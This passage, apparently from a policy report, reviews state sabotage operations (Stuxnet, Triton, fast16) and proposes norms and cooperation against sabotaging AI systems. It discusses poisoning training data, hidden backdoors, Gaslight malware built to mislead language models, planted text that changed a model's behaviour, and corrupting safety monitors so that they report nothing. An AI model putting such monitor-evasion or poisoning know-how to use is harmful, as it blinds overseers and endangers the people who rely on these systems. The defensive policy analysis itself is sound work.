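| What operators saw | A 21-second recording of normal sensor readings, played in a loop | Speed readings from just before the attack |
| Way in | An infected engineering computer, or a USB stick carrying a controller file | Copied itself across networks and USB sticks |

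Langner found that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings only during its pressure attack, although many accounts say it did so while changing the rotors' speed. The speed attack suspended the controller's normal program, so the figures in the controller's memory stopped updating, and any display that used them would have shown a steady speed. But 164 centrifuges slowing down together make a noticeable change in sound, which Langner thinks staff could have heard if they had taken off their ear protection.

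The pressure attack could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Langner thinks the attackers chose not to do this. A sudden mass failure would have led Iranian engineers to the cause, while rotors that broke early looked like the trouble Iran already had with an unreliable design. The need for secrecy therefore limited the damage. A saboteur who planned to attack only once, as the alleged CANOPY WING plan seems to have called for, would have less reason to hold back.

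The attackers behind Stuxnet had apparently lost their way of putting the malware directly on the right computers, so they made the 2009 version copy itself. It infected computers far from Natanz and crashed some of them, which led a small Belarusian antivirus company to discover it in 2010. But it did not wreck machinery in other factories, because it checked for particular equipment in sufficient numbers before changing any motor's speed.

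Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how many centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed. The usual figure of about 1,000 comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which drew on international inspectors' reports. Iran replaced that many in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Officials close to the inspectors put the normal failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year, or about 220 centrifuges in three months for a plant of that size, so breakage on this scale was unusual. The code also fits the target, because it returned the motors to 1,064 hertz, the design frequency of Iran's centrifuges according to an official in 2008. A badly made batch could still explain some or all of the losses, and the inspectors did not know whether Natanz used the motor controls that Stuxnet looked for.

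### How Iran responded

Iranian leaders played down the attack. President Ahmadinejad said it had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", and the head of the atomic energy agency said Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm. Iran briefly stopped enrichment in November 2010 without explanation, perhaps to clear the malware from its computers. Because the damage was unclear, the government could avoid admitting a humiliation it might have felt obliged to avenge.

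The delay is hard to measure. Albright and colleagues gave no figure in months and concluded only that Stuxnet may have set Iran back for a while. Six groups of centrifuges in the worst-hit part of the plant were still idle in August 2010. But the plant as a whole produced low-enriched uranium faster between November 2009 and February 2010 than it had before, and kept up the higher rate for months. Iran kept installing new centrifuges while the old ones were breaking. After February the plant used more uranium gas for each unit of output, which suggests the machines were running less efficiently.

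Iran's response bears on whether a sabotaged AI project would slow down or rush. Iran kept expanding and accepted waste, much as a developer might buy more chips to make up for unreliable ones. The inspectors' figures don't show that it also cut back on safety. The plant already expected centrifuges to break and could replace the extra ones that did, whereas an AI developer that lost confidence in its only frontier model would have no spare.

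Stuxnet did lasting damage to trust. According to Zero Day, Iranian engineers came to suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong.

Iran's cyber forces grew in the years after Stuxnet. Albright and colleagues had warned in 2010 that hostile states might feel justified in attacking American facilities, perhaps with modified Stuxnet code. By 2013 Langner counted Iran among roughly 30 countries with offensive cyber programmes. PolySwarm's *Targeting the Systems Behind the Mission*, a security company's bulletin from October 2026, lists the Iran-linked group CyberAv3ngers among the threats to American infrastructure. Iran had other reasons to build such forces, so it is uncertain how much Stuxnet contributed.

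Experts disagreed about who could repeat the attack. Langner argued that its methods would work against many other industrial targets, and that copying them did not require the resources of a state. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) concluded that such attacks are harder to build and easier to defend against than most people thought, and that they slightly strengthen powerful states against weaker ones. The known history fits Lindsay's view better so far, because operations as precise as Stuxnet have remained rare. AI that finds and exploits software flaws could make such attacks easier for groups without a state's resources, although it would not by itself supply the detailed knowledge of the plant that Stuxnet's designers had.

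The violence eventually came from the side that had carried out the sabotage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?* describes Israel's full-scale attack on Iranian nuclear and military sites in June 2025 and a larger joint attack with the United States in February 2026. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports that before the 2025 war, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a nuclear weapon in about nine months, and after it, in about a year. Albright's institute, quoted by Israel National News, judged the damage to be greater, saying that the strikes had left Iran, for the first time in more than 15 years, with no identifiable way to produce weapon-grade uranium in its centrifuge plants.

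Covert sabotage failed to prevent those wars, though its supporters can argue that it helped postpone them. The record is not enough to settle whether it did, because sanctions, negotiations and Iran's own decisions also affected the pace of its programme. The record does show that saboteurs may turn to open force when covert methods achieve too little. *Superintelligence Strategy* sets out the same order of escalation for AI projects.

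### Triton and the last safeguard

In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant with malware now known as Triton. These controllers work separately from the equipment that runs the plant, and shut the process down if pressure, temperature or another reading passes a dangerous limit. An intruder who can reprogram them can prevent that shutdown. If the process then passes its limits, by accident or because the intruder pushes it there, an explosion or toxic gas release could kill people at the plant and nearby.

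Triton accidentally caused a fault in the controllers, and the plant shut down as designed. This happened twice, and investigators found the malware after the second shutdown. The public response came years later from another country, the United States, which sanctioned a Russian government research institute in 2020 and unsealed an indictment against one of its employees in 2022. The indictment alleges that he and others later tried to hack an American company that ran similar facilities.

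Stuxnet's pressure attack also took over a protection system, but Langner believes that its designers monitored the centrifuges so they could stop the attack before a disaster. He points out that the later speed attack left the protection system alone. Triton targeted equipment whose only purpose was to prevent accidents, so it is the clearest case of sabotage that endangered bystanders, even though nobody was hurt.

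AI developers rely on similar safeguards, including monitors that flag dangerous behaviour and mechanisms that halt a model. If a saboteur corrupted a monitor so that it reported nothing, the operators would see the same thing they see when nothing is wrong. Engineers could copy the feature that saved the Saudi plant by making an AI system stop whenever its monitor fails a check. This would protect against clumsy tampering, but not against a saboteur who could make the monitor pass the check.

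### Fast16 and the false simulations

Triton and Stuxnet interfered with machinery, but an older piece of malware, fast16, changed the results of scientific calculations. That makes it the closest known precedent for corrupting an AI model. SentinelLABS's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026) was the first public description of fast16 and dates its main components to 2005. When an infected computer loaded certain engineering programs, fast16 altered them in memory, so the files on disk still looked intact.

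Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Engineers mostly use them for work such as car crash tests, but they can also simulate an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a uranium core until a chain reaction begins. The Fast16 malware interfered with a simulation only when the user was modelling high explosives and the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium's normal density is about 19, and Symantec says it can pass 30 only under the shock of an implosion.

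From that point, one version of the attack on LS-DYNA gradually reduced the calculated pressure. The share of the true value that it left was

1 − 0.99 × (*d* − 30)/30,

where *d* is the density. At a density of 31, the program reported about 97 per cent of the true pressure, and at 33 about 90 per cent. David Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have noticed a reduction of 1 to 5 per cent, which by this formula corresponds to densities up to 31.5. Beyond that, an expert might have seen that the figures did not fit together.

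Analysts disagree about how the false results would have misled the engineers. Albright thinks they would have concluded that a sound design had failed and wasted months trying to fix it. But in Symantec's test, the altered program showed the material compressing more than it really would, which could make a poor design look good. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), written before Symantec had identified the simulations, contains a similar guess, that engineers would overestimate a material's strength and build something that failed early. Symantec leaves the question open. A false success would be more dangerous than a false failure, which mainly wastes time, because it could put a faulty explosive device into someone's hands. Albright doubts that the errors would have reached real hardware.

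A suspicious engineer would normally repeat a calculation on another computer, so Fast16's designers made it copy itself to other machines on the same network, where it would produce the same wrong answer. It checked addresses before copying itself, to avoid leaving that network. Stuxnet's second version had no comparable limit. The difference suggests that saboteurs can limit the spread of their code if they are willing to reach fewer targets.

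The Fast16 malware contains clues to how its victims responded. It has instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers added support for at least one older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers had noticed something odd, blamed the software and gone back to an earlier version, and that the saboteurs then tampered with that version too. If so, someone was reporting the engineers' choices to the saboteurs. AI developers who return to an earlier model after finding a fault face a similar risk, because an intruder who still has access may corrupt that model as well.

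Albright is confident that the target was Iran's nuclear weapons work, but he does not exclude North Korea or Syria. The name fast16 appeared in 2017 in files stolen from the US National Security Agency, on a list of other intruders that the agency's hackers were to leave alone. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the United States or an ally was responsible, but does not prove it. Someone uploaded a sample to a public malware database the same year. A SentinelOne researcher found the sample in 2019 but did not work out its purpose until years later, when he and a colleague used AI to analyse it. Nobody has established whether the victims ever found fast16.

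The disclosure of fast16, two decades after the operation, may lead engineers who read about it to doubt results that were correct. Zero Day describes the disclosure as a reminder to Iranian engineers that digital sabotage can reach any part of their programme. The Chinese security company Antiy took a hostile view of the disclosure in *A Psychological Warfare to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*.

### What is publicly known about sabotage of AI

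Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 resemble sabotage of AI, but none is a proven case of one state corrupting a rival's model, and some are thefts. In *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

The strikes on Amazon's cloud facilities in March 2026 were physical attacks, so they were at most a form of denial. China's accusation about Nvidia's H20 chip remains unproven.

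There is clearer evidence that states have deceived AI systems than that they have corrupted them. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) also mentions Gaslight, malware that SentinelOne attributes with high confidence to hackers aligned with North Korea. Security teams increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files. Like the decoy guns at Zhurihe, Gaslight deceives a model without altering it. It contains a stream of fake system-failure messages meant to mislead the model about whether its session is working properly.

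Text that Pliny the Liberator planted in public code changed how a commercial model behaved, but Pliny is a private researcher. A state that had done the same would have good reason to keep it secret. Nobody publicly described Fast16 for about 20 years, and militaries have used large language models for only a few years, so the public record is a weak guide to what intelligence agencies have already tried.

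### Whether sabotage of AI would go the same way

The peaceful outcomes are weak evidence that sabotage doesn't lead to war. Fast16's victims may never have known about it, which leaves three operations that a victim could have retaliated for. Even if each discovered operation had a one-in-three chance of leading to war, there would be about a 30% chance that all three ended peacefully. The sample is also biased toward operations that failed, spread too far or leaked. It omits those whose damage the victims repaired without telling anyone, and would omit any disaster that everyone took for an accident.

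The saboteurs also chose their targets. Lindsay argues that cyber attacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact, because the attacker can then expect the victim not to respond with much greater force. Iran and Saudi Arabia had no nuclear weapons, and although the Soviet Union did, the doctored goods harmed its economy and weapons development without threatening its ability to retaliate. An attack on a frontier AI project that a nuclear-armed government saw as essential to its survival would be a harder test of the victim's restraint than any of these cases.

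The developers of the most carefully limited operations could also test their sabotage in advance, which an AI saboteur may be unable to do. LS-DYNA and AUTODYN were commercial products, so fast16's developers could have bought copies and checked the fault on them. Stuxnet's developers ran a sabotage test in the United States in early 2006, before anyone installed the malware in Iran. A state that poisons a rival's training data usually can't run such a test first.

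None of the sabotaged systems had much freedom to act. A centrifuge controller could break centrifuges, and a corrupted simulation could mislead the people who read it, but neither could write software, send messages or resist an engineer who wanted to switch it off. The physical limits of the machine contained much of the harm, whatever mistakes the saboteur made. An AI agent with access to many networks would not have those limits. The victims' reactions are more likely to carry over to AI, because an engineer who finds a strange fault in a model will have to decide, as fast16's victims did, whether to blame the software or suspect an enemy.

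## Rules that would put some systems off limits

If rival governments promised to leave certain systems alone and usually kept the promise, an engineer who found a strange fault in one of them would have less reason to suspect an enemy. Governments have agreed on such norms for computer networks since 2015, but these do not mention AI. Researchers have proposed stricter norms for nuclear command systems and financial data. These proposals are a better guide to what a rule against sabotaging AI might contain.

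### The United Nations norms

In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015), experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, recommended eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. That December the General Assembly unanimously called on member states to follow the report's guidance, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN research database. Experts from 25 countries reaffirmed and explained the norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). The norms are voluntary, and both groups wrote that the norms do not prohibit anything international law allows.

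Under the best-known norm, states should not carry out cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its services to the public. The text does not mention peacetime, although people often describe the norm as a peacetime rule. It covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so it adds little to existing law. Each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical, and the 2021 experts gave hospitals, power, water, transport, finance and elections as examples. A model that balances an electricity grid or dispatches ambulances would therefore qualify almost anywhere. A frontier model would qualify if its government listed it, while a missile-warning model is a doubtful case because it serves the armed forces. The word "intentionally" also leaves a gap, because a state that poisoned a public dataset to reach a military model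 could say it never meant to harm a hospital whose model learned from the same data.

Under a second norm, states should take "reasonable steps to ensure the integrity of the supply chain" and try to prevent "harmful hidden functions". The 2021 experts said these functions include backdoors, so the norm would cover a chip with a hidden circuit or a model sold with a hidden trigger. It less clearly covers a free dataset. The norm is mainly about governments policing suppliers. A state that doctored its own exports would defeat the norm's purpose, but the text does not explicitly forbid this.

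The norm on emergency response teams protects the specialists who contain cyberattacks and repair the damage. States should not harm these teams' information systems or use the teams to carry out attacks. The norm covers AI only where a team relies on it, for example a model that examines suspicious files, which is the kind the Gaslight malware is designed to mislead. A government could extend the same protection to the people who find and repair faults in AI models, since their work is similar.

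Compliance is hard to measure because states rarely admit to breaking the norms, but it is clearly incomplete. The United Nations experts wrote in 2021 that harmful cyber activity against critical infrastructure had "become increasingly serious". The Triton malware, which the United States blames on a Russian government institute, reached a Saudi plant's safety controllers two years after a Russian expert helped write the norms. North Korea stole about $2 billion from at least 38 countries in five years, according to a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The large powers seem to have left one another's financial records intact, but the only evidence is that no cases are known, and careful sabotage could go undetected.

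### Keeping out of nuclear command systems

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who chaired CNAS, suggested a narrower promise in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig, 2014). He wanted the United States, Russia and China to rule out cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems, according to *CNAS*, a POLITICO news summary (Marks, 2014). The summary says he also wanted the United States to discuss with them renouncing cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, even if other cyber conflict between the three grew worse. Danzig believed a "fragile norm" already existed, because apparently none of the three had used hacking to physically attack another.

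American and Chinese experts later considered a ban on breaking in at all, including to spy. Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, report on four years of work by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. They describe several ways for the two countries to keep out of the core of each other's nuclear command systems:

- Both agree on a general description of the core, such as warning satellites, radars, command posts, the links between them and their power supplies.
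- Each gives the other a list of the parts it wants left alone, with or without a list in return.
- Neither names anything in advance, but if one finds an intruder in a core system and suspects the other, it complains, and the other withdraws or explains itself.

Either country could also limit its promise to peacetime.

Suppose State B finds State A's code on a server that feeds B's missile-warning model. Under the third option, B tells A, and A removes the code. B reveals that the server matters and that its engineers can detect A's tools, but it doesn't have to hand over a map of its network. A has to admit, at least privately, that the code was its own. Both may find this easier to accept than the risk that B, in a crisis, would take the code as preparation for a first strike.

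The Chinese participants generally welcomed such promises, which they thought would reduce the pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and raise its alert levels. They also doubted that China could mount an equally effective attack on the American system, so China would be giving up less. The American experts mostly considered the promises inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would start any conflict, wanted to keep a way to limit its ability to escalate, and doubted that it would keep its word. The Americans did want a commitment to control hackers acting for or from either country, but the Chinese doubted that one was feasible.

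Perkovich and Levite (2021), in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, argue that either country can take precautions without waiting for the other. Levite and colleagues suggest a rule that would take little effort to adopt, under which only the leader who can authorise nuclear weapons could authorise a cyberattack on a nuclear command system. A president would have good reason to want this rule even if the rival did nothing, because it prevents a junior officer from starting a nuclear crisis by mistakenly hacking such a system.

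### Financial data and shared dependence

Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017), in *Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*, proposed a rule that would apply in both peace and war. States would promise not to deliberately corrupt "financial institutions' data and algorithms" or help anyone else do so. Because the wording includes algorithms, it would already protect a bank's AI models. States would also respond promptly when another country asked for help stopping such an attack launched from their territory.

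The proposal relies on countries sharing one financial system. An attack on a power grid mostly hurts one country and its neighbours, but false records could bankrupt a bank whose failure then spreads abroad. *Toward A Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (Maurer and Nyikos, 2017), a version of the proposal written for the G20, compares such a failure to the collapse of Lehman Brothers and to the Asian crisis of 1997, which began with Thailand's currency. It warns that an attacker may leave these effects out of its damage estimates. The United States reportedly decided against a cyberattack on Iraqi banks in 2003. A report quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Protecting Financial Stability* says American officials feared setting a precedent.

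The rule deals with corruption first and leaves shutdowns for later. Large banks prepare for a sudden halt, but participants in an MIT study also quoted by the Carnegie Endowment thought slow corruption of accounts might cause more havoc. The false entries would get into the backups before anyone noticed. AI developers face the same problem when they go back to an earlier copy of a model and find the fault already there.

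A short calculation shows when shared dependence is enough to restrain a state. Suppose that it gains *g* from corrupting a rival's data, and that there is a chance *q* that the damage spreads back to it, at a cost of *L*. It has a selfish reason to hold back if

*q* × *L* > *g*.

With invented values of 10 for *g* and 200 for *L*, any chance above 5 per cent is enough to deter a country. A country with few links to foreign banks might have an *L* of only 20, and would go ahead unless the chance was above 50 per cent. Maurer and Nyikos accept that a few isolated states would ignore the norm, but argue that the states which had endorsed it would be more united against violators and have a clearer basis for retaliating.

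### What a rule for AI might forbid

By the same reasoning, some kinds of AI sabotage would endanger the saboteur as well as the victim. If A corrupts the model that B uses to detect a nuclear attack, a false alarm could lead B to launch missiles at A. If A disables the controls B's engineers use to monitor and stop a frontier model, A is also exposed to whatever the model does next. And if A poisons public training data, its own developers may download it, since American and Chinese companies both train models on data from the open internet.

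Damage to a drone at the front is very unlikely to spread back to A, and A may gain a lot from it. Few governments would promise to leave such a system alone during a war, and many would accept an attack that only shut it down, provided the attacker respected the laws of war. B's officers would at least know they had lost the drone.

A rule along these lines might treat particular acts as follows.

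| Act | Would the rule forbid it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a missile-warning model | Yes, in peace and war | A false alarm could start a nuclear war |
| Making a frontier model's safety monitor report nothing | Yes, in peace and war | Engineers could lose control without knowing |
| Poisoning a public dataset | Yes, in peace and war | The damage can reach any developer who uses it |
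| Poisoning one army's targeting model | Disputed | It could weaken an enemy or misdirect fire at civilians |
| Cutting the power to a frontier AI data centre | No, though other laws might | The owner knows at once |
| Jamming a drone in war | No | The effect is local and temporary |

Nuclear warning systems need broader protection than other systems. Levite and colleagues mention a possible agreement on satellites that would ban spoofing but allow jamming. The same distinction, between corrupting a system and denying its use, suits most AI systems. But losing missile warning during a war may also make a government fear a first strike, so the rule for nuclear warning systems would have to forbid both.

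Not all recent proposals for AI favour putting systems off limits. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on states being free to sabotage each other's frontier projects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) even cites it as a prominent example of arms control for military AI. A ban on corrupting AI systems could coexist with MAIM if states threatened only denial, such as cutting off a data centre's power. But the MAIM proposal includes covert damage to a model's training among its early, milder steps. A saboteur who only wants the model to perform badly cannot promise to leave its safety intact, because the experiments on emergent misalignment showed that a narrow fault can spread to a model's general conduct. The ban would therefore remove some of MAIM's quieter options and leave the more visible ones, which are more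 likely to start a war, and supporters of MAIM could fairly object to that.

American and Chinese military writing doesn't exempt AI either. US cyber doctrine includes covert manipulation of an enemy's networks, and China's military newspaper has recommended attacking the systems behind a rival's AI. But these are general statements about how to fight, so a government could keep them and still promise not to interfere with nuclear warning systems or safety monitors.

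### Spying that looks like sabotage

*AI and International Security*, Puscas's study for the UN's disarmament research institute, divides attacks on AI into those on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly means stealing from a system, corrupting it and shutting it down. A rule could allow theft and ban corruption, but both begin with the same intrusion. The same difficulty arises with weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* points out that a state planning to disable missiles by hacking will almost certainly have to break into the missile systems beforehand.

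For nuclear command systems, the simplest answer is to ban every intrusion and let states gather intelligence by other means. States could lose early warning of an attack, which hacking can provide, and Levite and colleagues note that such intelligence can strengthen deterrence. The ban would be harder to justify for frontier AI, because spying may be the only way for A to learn that B's project is dangerous, or that it is harmless and needs no sabotage.

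For frontier projects, a rule could instead forbid intruders to change anything or leave anything behind. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed something similar for banks in 2010, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment. Their agreement would have banned preparations for an attack, including planting logic bombs, which are hidden code that does damage later. For AI, the rule would forbid altering data, weights or monitoring software, and leaving code that could alter them later. If B's engineers captured an intruder's tool, they might be able to tell whether it could only copy files. But they could not be sure that the intruder had no second tool, so B would still have some reason to worry.

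Governments can also check their own operations. Levite and colleagues recommend several reviews of every cyber operation, including a technical review of whether it will have the intended effect and no others. An honest reviewer would struggle to approve poisoning a warning model that A had no copy of and could not test. A could adopt this review secretly and without a treaty.

### Proving a violation

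Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz cite two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for an AI model, because methods for examining its internal workings are not yet reliable enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

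Even if B proved that someone had poisoned its model, it might blame the wrong country. Levite and colleagues describe how Russian hackers reportedly took over Iranian hackers' tools and used them against targets in at least 35 countries. The malware used against the 2018 Winter Olympics contained forged traces that pointed to North Korea.

Maurer and colleagues try to reduce this problem with the duty to assist, which moves some of the burden of attribution away from the victim. Suppose poisoned documents reach a public dataset from servers in country A, and country B asks A for the server records. A may then find a criminal group and stop it. A refusal would make other countries suspicious, but it would not prove A was responsible, because A might be protecting an unrelated spying operation. The United Nations experts also warned that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be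 enough to hold that country responsible.

Public data is the easiest part of the rule to enforce. Researchers in neutral State C can download the same documents, train a small model on them and publish what they find, without access to either rival's secrets. Nobody outside B can check its missile-warning model this way, and a violation would matter most there. For that model, the rule would depend on A's leaders understanding that a false alarm in B could kill them too. That is a strong reason to hold back in peacetime, but a weaker one if they already expect a nuclear war and hope to win it by blinding B first.

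### Shared systems and protected labels

A ban that covers nuclear warning must account for equipment that also has other uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) points out that Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack satellites. The United States might strike a radar during a conventional war to protect its satellites, and Russia might mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. If the rule protects the radar, the United States gives up a useful target, and Russia has a reason to connect more of its weapons to the radar.

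Most of the rule could avoid this problem by banning methods of attack instead of protecting a list of places. A ban on poisoning public data applies whether an army or a hospital uses the data. Maurer and Nyikos likewise wanted the financial norm to cover all institutions, since states were more likely to accept and keep such a rule. Only nuclear command would need an agreed description or a list. Negotiators could keep the list short by starting with the warning systems in which AI is most likely to become a single point of failure, one of the factors CNAS (2025) uses to assess how AI affects nuclear risk.

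Forbidding a method also makes false labels less useful. Under the UN norms, each state decides which of its infrastructure counts as critical, so B could call its drone-control centre a safety system. If the rule only forbade A to corrupt the centre's safety monitor, A could still shut down the whole centre in a war, and B would gain little from the label.

This does not work for nuclear warning, because the rule would forbid shutdowns as well. Negotiators could borrow from the norm on response teams, which protects the teams but forbids states to use them for attacks. A radar that guided weapons against satellites would then lose its protection. But A would have to decide in the middle of a war whether B had used the radar that way, and B would still need it to detect incoming nuclear missiles. B would be safer keeping its warning radars out of other military work. Levite and colleagues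 include isolating dedicated nuclear systems among the steps a country can take by itself, though B would then have to pay for a second set of radars.

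## How rivals could help keep each other's AI under control

If State B's warning software reports an attack that nobody has launched, B may fire missiles at State A, whether sabotage or a mistake in training caused the false alarm. A promise not to interfere with the software protects A only against sabotage. A would be safer still if B tested its software well and B's officers could overrule it, so A has a selfish reason to help B with both. The United States reasoned in a similar way during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about the locks it was putting on nuclear weapons.

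### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. The soldiers who guard the weapon do not have the code, and headquarters sends it only with an order to use the weapon. A thief or rogue officer who seized the weapon therefore could not set it off as its designers intended. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

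The idea gained support after members of Congress toured NATO bases in December 1960. They found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, with little more than an American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who travelled with them, pressed for a lock on the bombs. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, designed one, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries.

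The United States shared basic designs of locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, also described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both governments wanted to prevent an accidental war and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. It is uncertain how much Soviet designers learned from the Americans, because Soviet leaders already had reasons to keep nuclear weapons out of their generals' hands.

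A lock also works only if its owner is willing to use it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, armed forces can defeat a safeguard that their own government installed, and a rival that had supplied the safeguard would have no way of seeing this.

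### Why the United States held back elsewhere

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines when states share nuclear safety technology with rivals. He argues that this depends heavily on how complex the technology is. One engineer can explain a simple lock to another in a conversation. More advanced safeguards are part of the weapon's design, so explaining them reveals more about the weapon, and the recipient also needs practical knowledge that engineers usually acquire by working together. Sharing them therefore depends on scientists in the two countries who already trust each other.

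Cooperation between the United States and Russia is the most successful case. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together for years to protect Russian warheads and nuclear material from theft and accidents.

American scientists also worked with Chinese laboratories in the 1990s on guarding nuclear material. The cooperation ended after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American weapon designs. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007 that the Clinton administration had refused to share the locks with China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. The Bush administration considered offering them to Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001, but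 held back because it had the same fear and because officials worried that the offer would break the treaty against spreading nuclear weapons. The United States instead gave Pakistan almost $100 million in help with security around the weapons, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and training.

These cases fit Ding's argument, but they can't show that trust between scientists was decisive. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and on better terms with Washington than the Soviet Union had ever been, so its government might have accepted help even from strangers. China and the United States were growing more suspicious of each other for reasons unrelated to their laboratories.

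A written procedure for testing an AI warning model resembles the early locks, because A can describe it without access to B's software. A monitor that has to work inside B's classified model is more like the later locks. A's engineers could hardly adapt it without learning how the model works, and B would have to trust them with that knowledge.

### Danzig on losing control

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, who proposed that the great powers keep out of each other's nuclear command systems, makes a broader case for helping opponents. He accepts that the American military has good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals, but writes that "superiority is not synonymous with security". Superiority may deter attacks but not accidents. New technology also spreads quickly to countries that may spend less on safety, and an accident with their AI systems or pathogens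 could harm Americans too.

Danzig expects complex new technologies to produce accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage. He treats sabotage as something the United States will suffer and should prepare for, and his summary does not consider whether the United States should sabotage others. But his reasoning bears on that question, because anything that makes an opponent's AI harder to control adds to a danger he thinks Americans share.

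In a Breaking Defense interview, *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), Danzig said that "error is as important as malevolence". One of his examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which was more powerful than its designers had predicted and contaminated over 600 people. He therefore wants the United States to help its opponents "facilitate their control and minimize their risks of accidents", which he calls the most demanding of his recommendations. His suggestions include agreed ways of reporting accidents, shared controls and common plans for emergencies. He also doubts that keeping a person in charge of each decision will do much good.

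### What rivals could share about AI

The simplest way for one rival to help the other would be to share a test method. Suppose A's engineers discover that their warning model raises false alarms when two satellites report different times. They could tell B to test for this without saying which satellites were involved or how they fixed the fault. B could then run the test in private and would not have to tell A whether its model had failed.

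Incident reports would let each side learn from the other's AI accidents and explain its own systems' strange behaviour before the other side mistook it for an attack. In a similar agreement in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They also promised to report signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. Poisoned data in an AI model used for missile warning would be the same kind of interference.

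A and B could also exchange ways to detect tampering, such as methods for finding backdoors or checking whether a chip has calculated correctly. If A has already hidden a backdoor in B's model, a good detection method would help B find it. A would have to withhold the method, supply a version that misses the backdoor, or give up the operation. Sharing a method that works would therefore be better evidence of A's intentions than a promise, though the evidence would be weaker if A had other, undetectable ways into the system.

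Finally, the two countries could assure each other that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for this when they met in Lima in November 2024. The published statement on nuclear weapons covered only the decision to use them, though Bucknall and colleagues describe the agreement as also keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. A country could therefore honour the statement while letting AI filter its warning data, even if its president saw only the software's conclusions before deciding.

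Fujimoto and Benz call steps like these confidence-building measures. They think it may be too early for arms control that limits military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from it. Governments can share information about risks without giving anything up first.

### Which areas of research are safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of technical AI safety in which rivals might cooperate. For each, they asked whether cooperation could advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

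| Area | Why cooperation could be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as checking how much computing power a project used | It confirms a claim a country has already made, so it need not reveal new abilities | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a partner may build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | They mostly write down what both sides already know, and nobody needs access to a model | A country may push for standards that favour its own companies |
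| Infrastructure, such as shared computers or testing software | Some testing software reveals little about the country that uses it | A partner may misuse the computers or plant a backdoor |
| Evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do and how safe it is | Tests for false or biased answers need no military secrets | Tests of hacking ability may reveal secrets; methods for getting the best out of a model may improve it |

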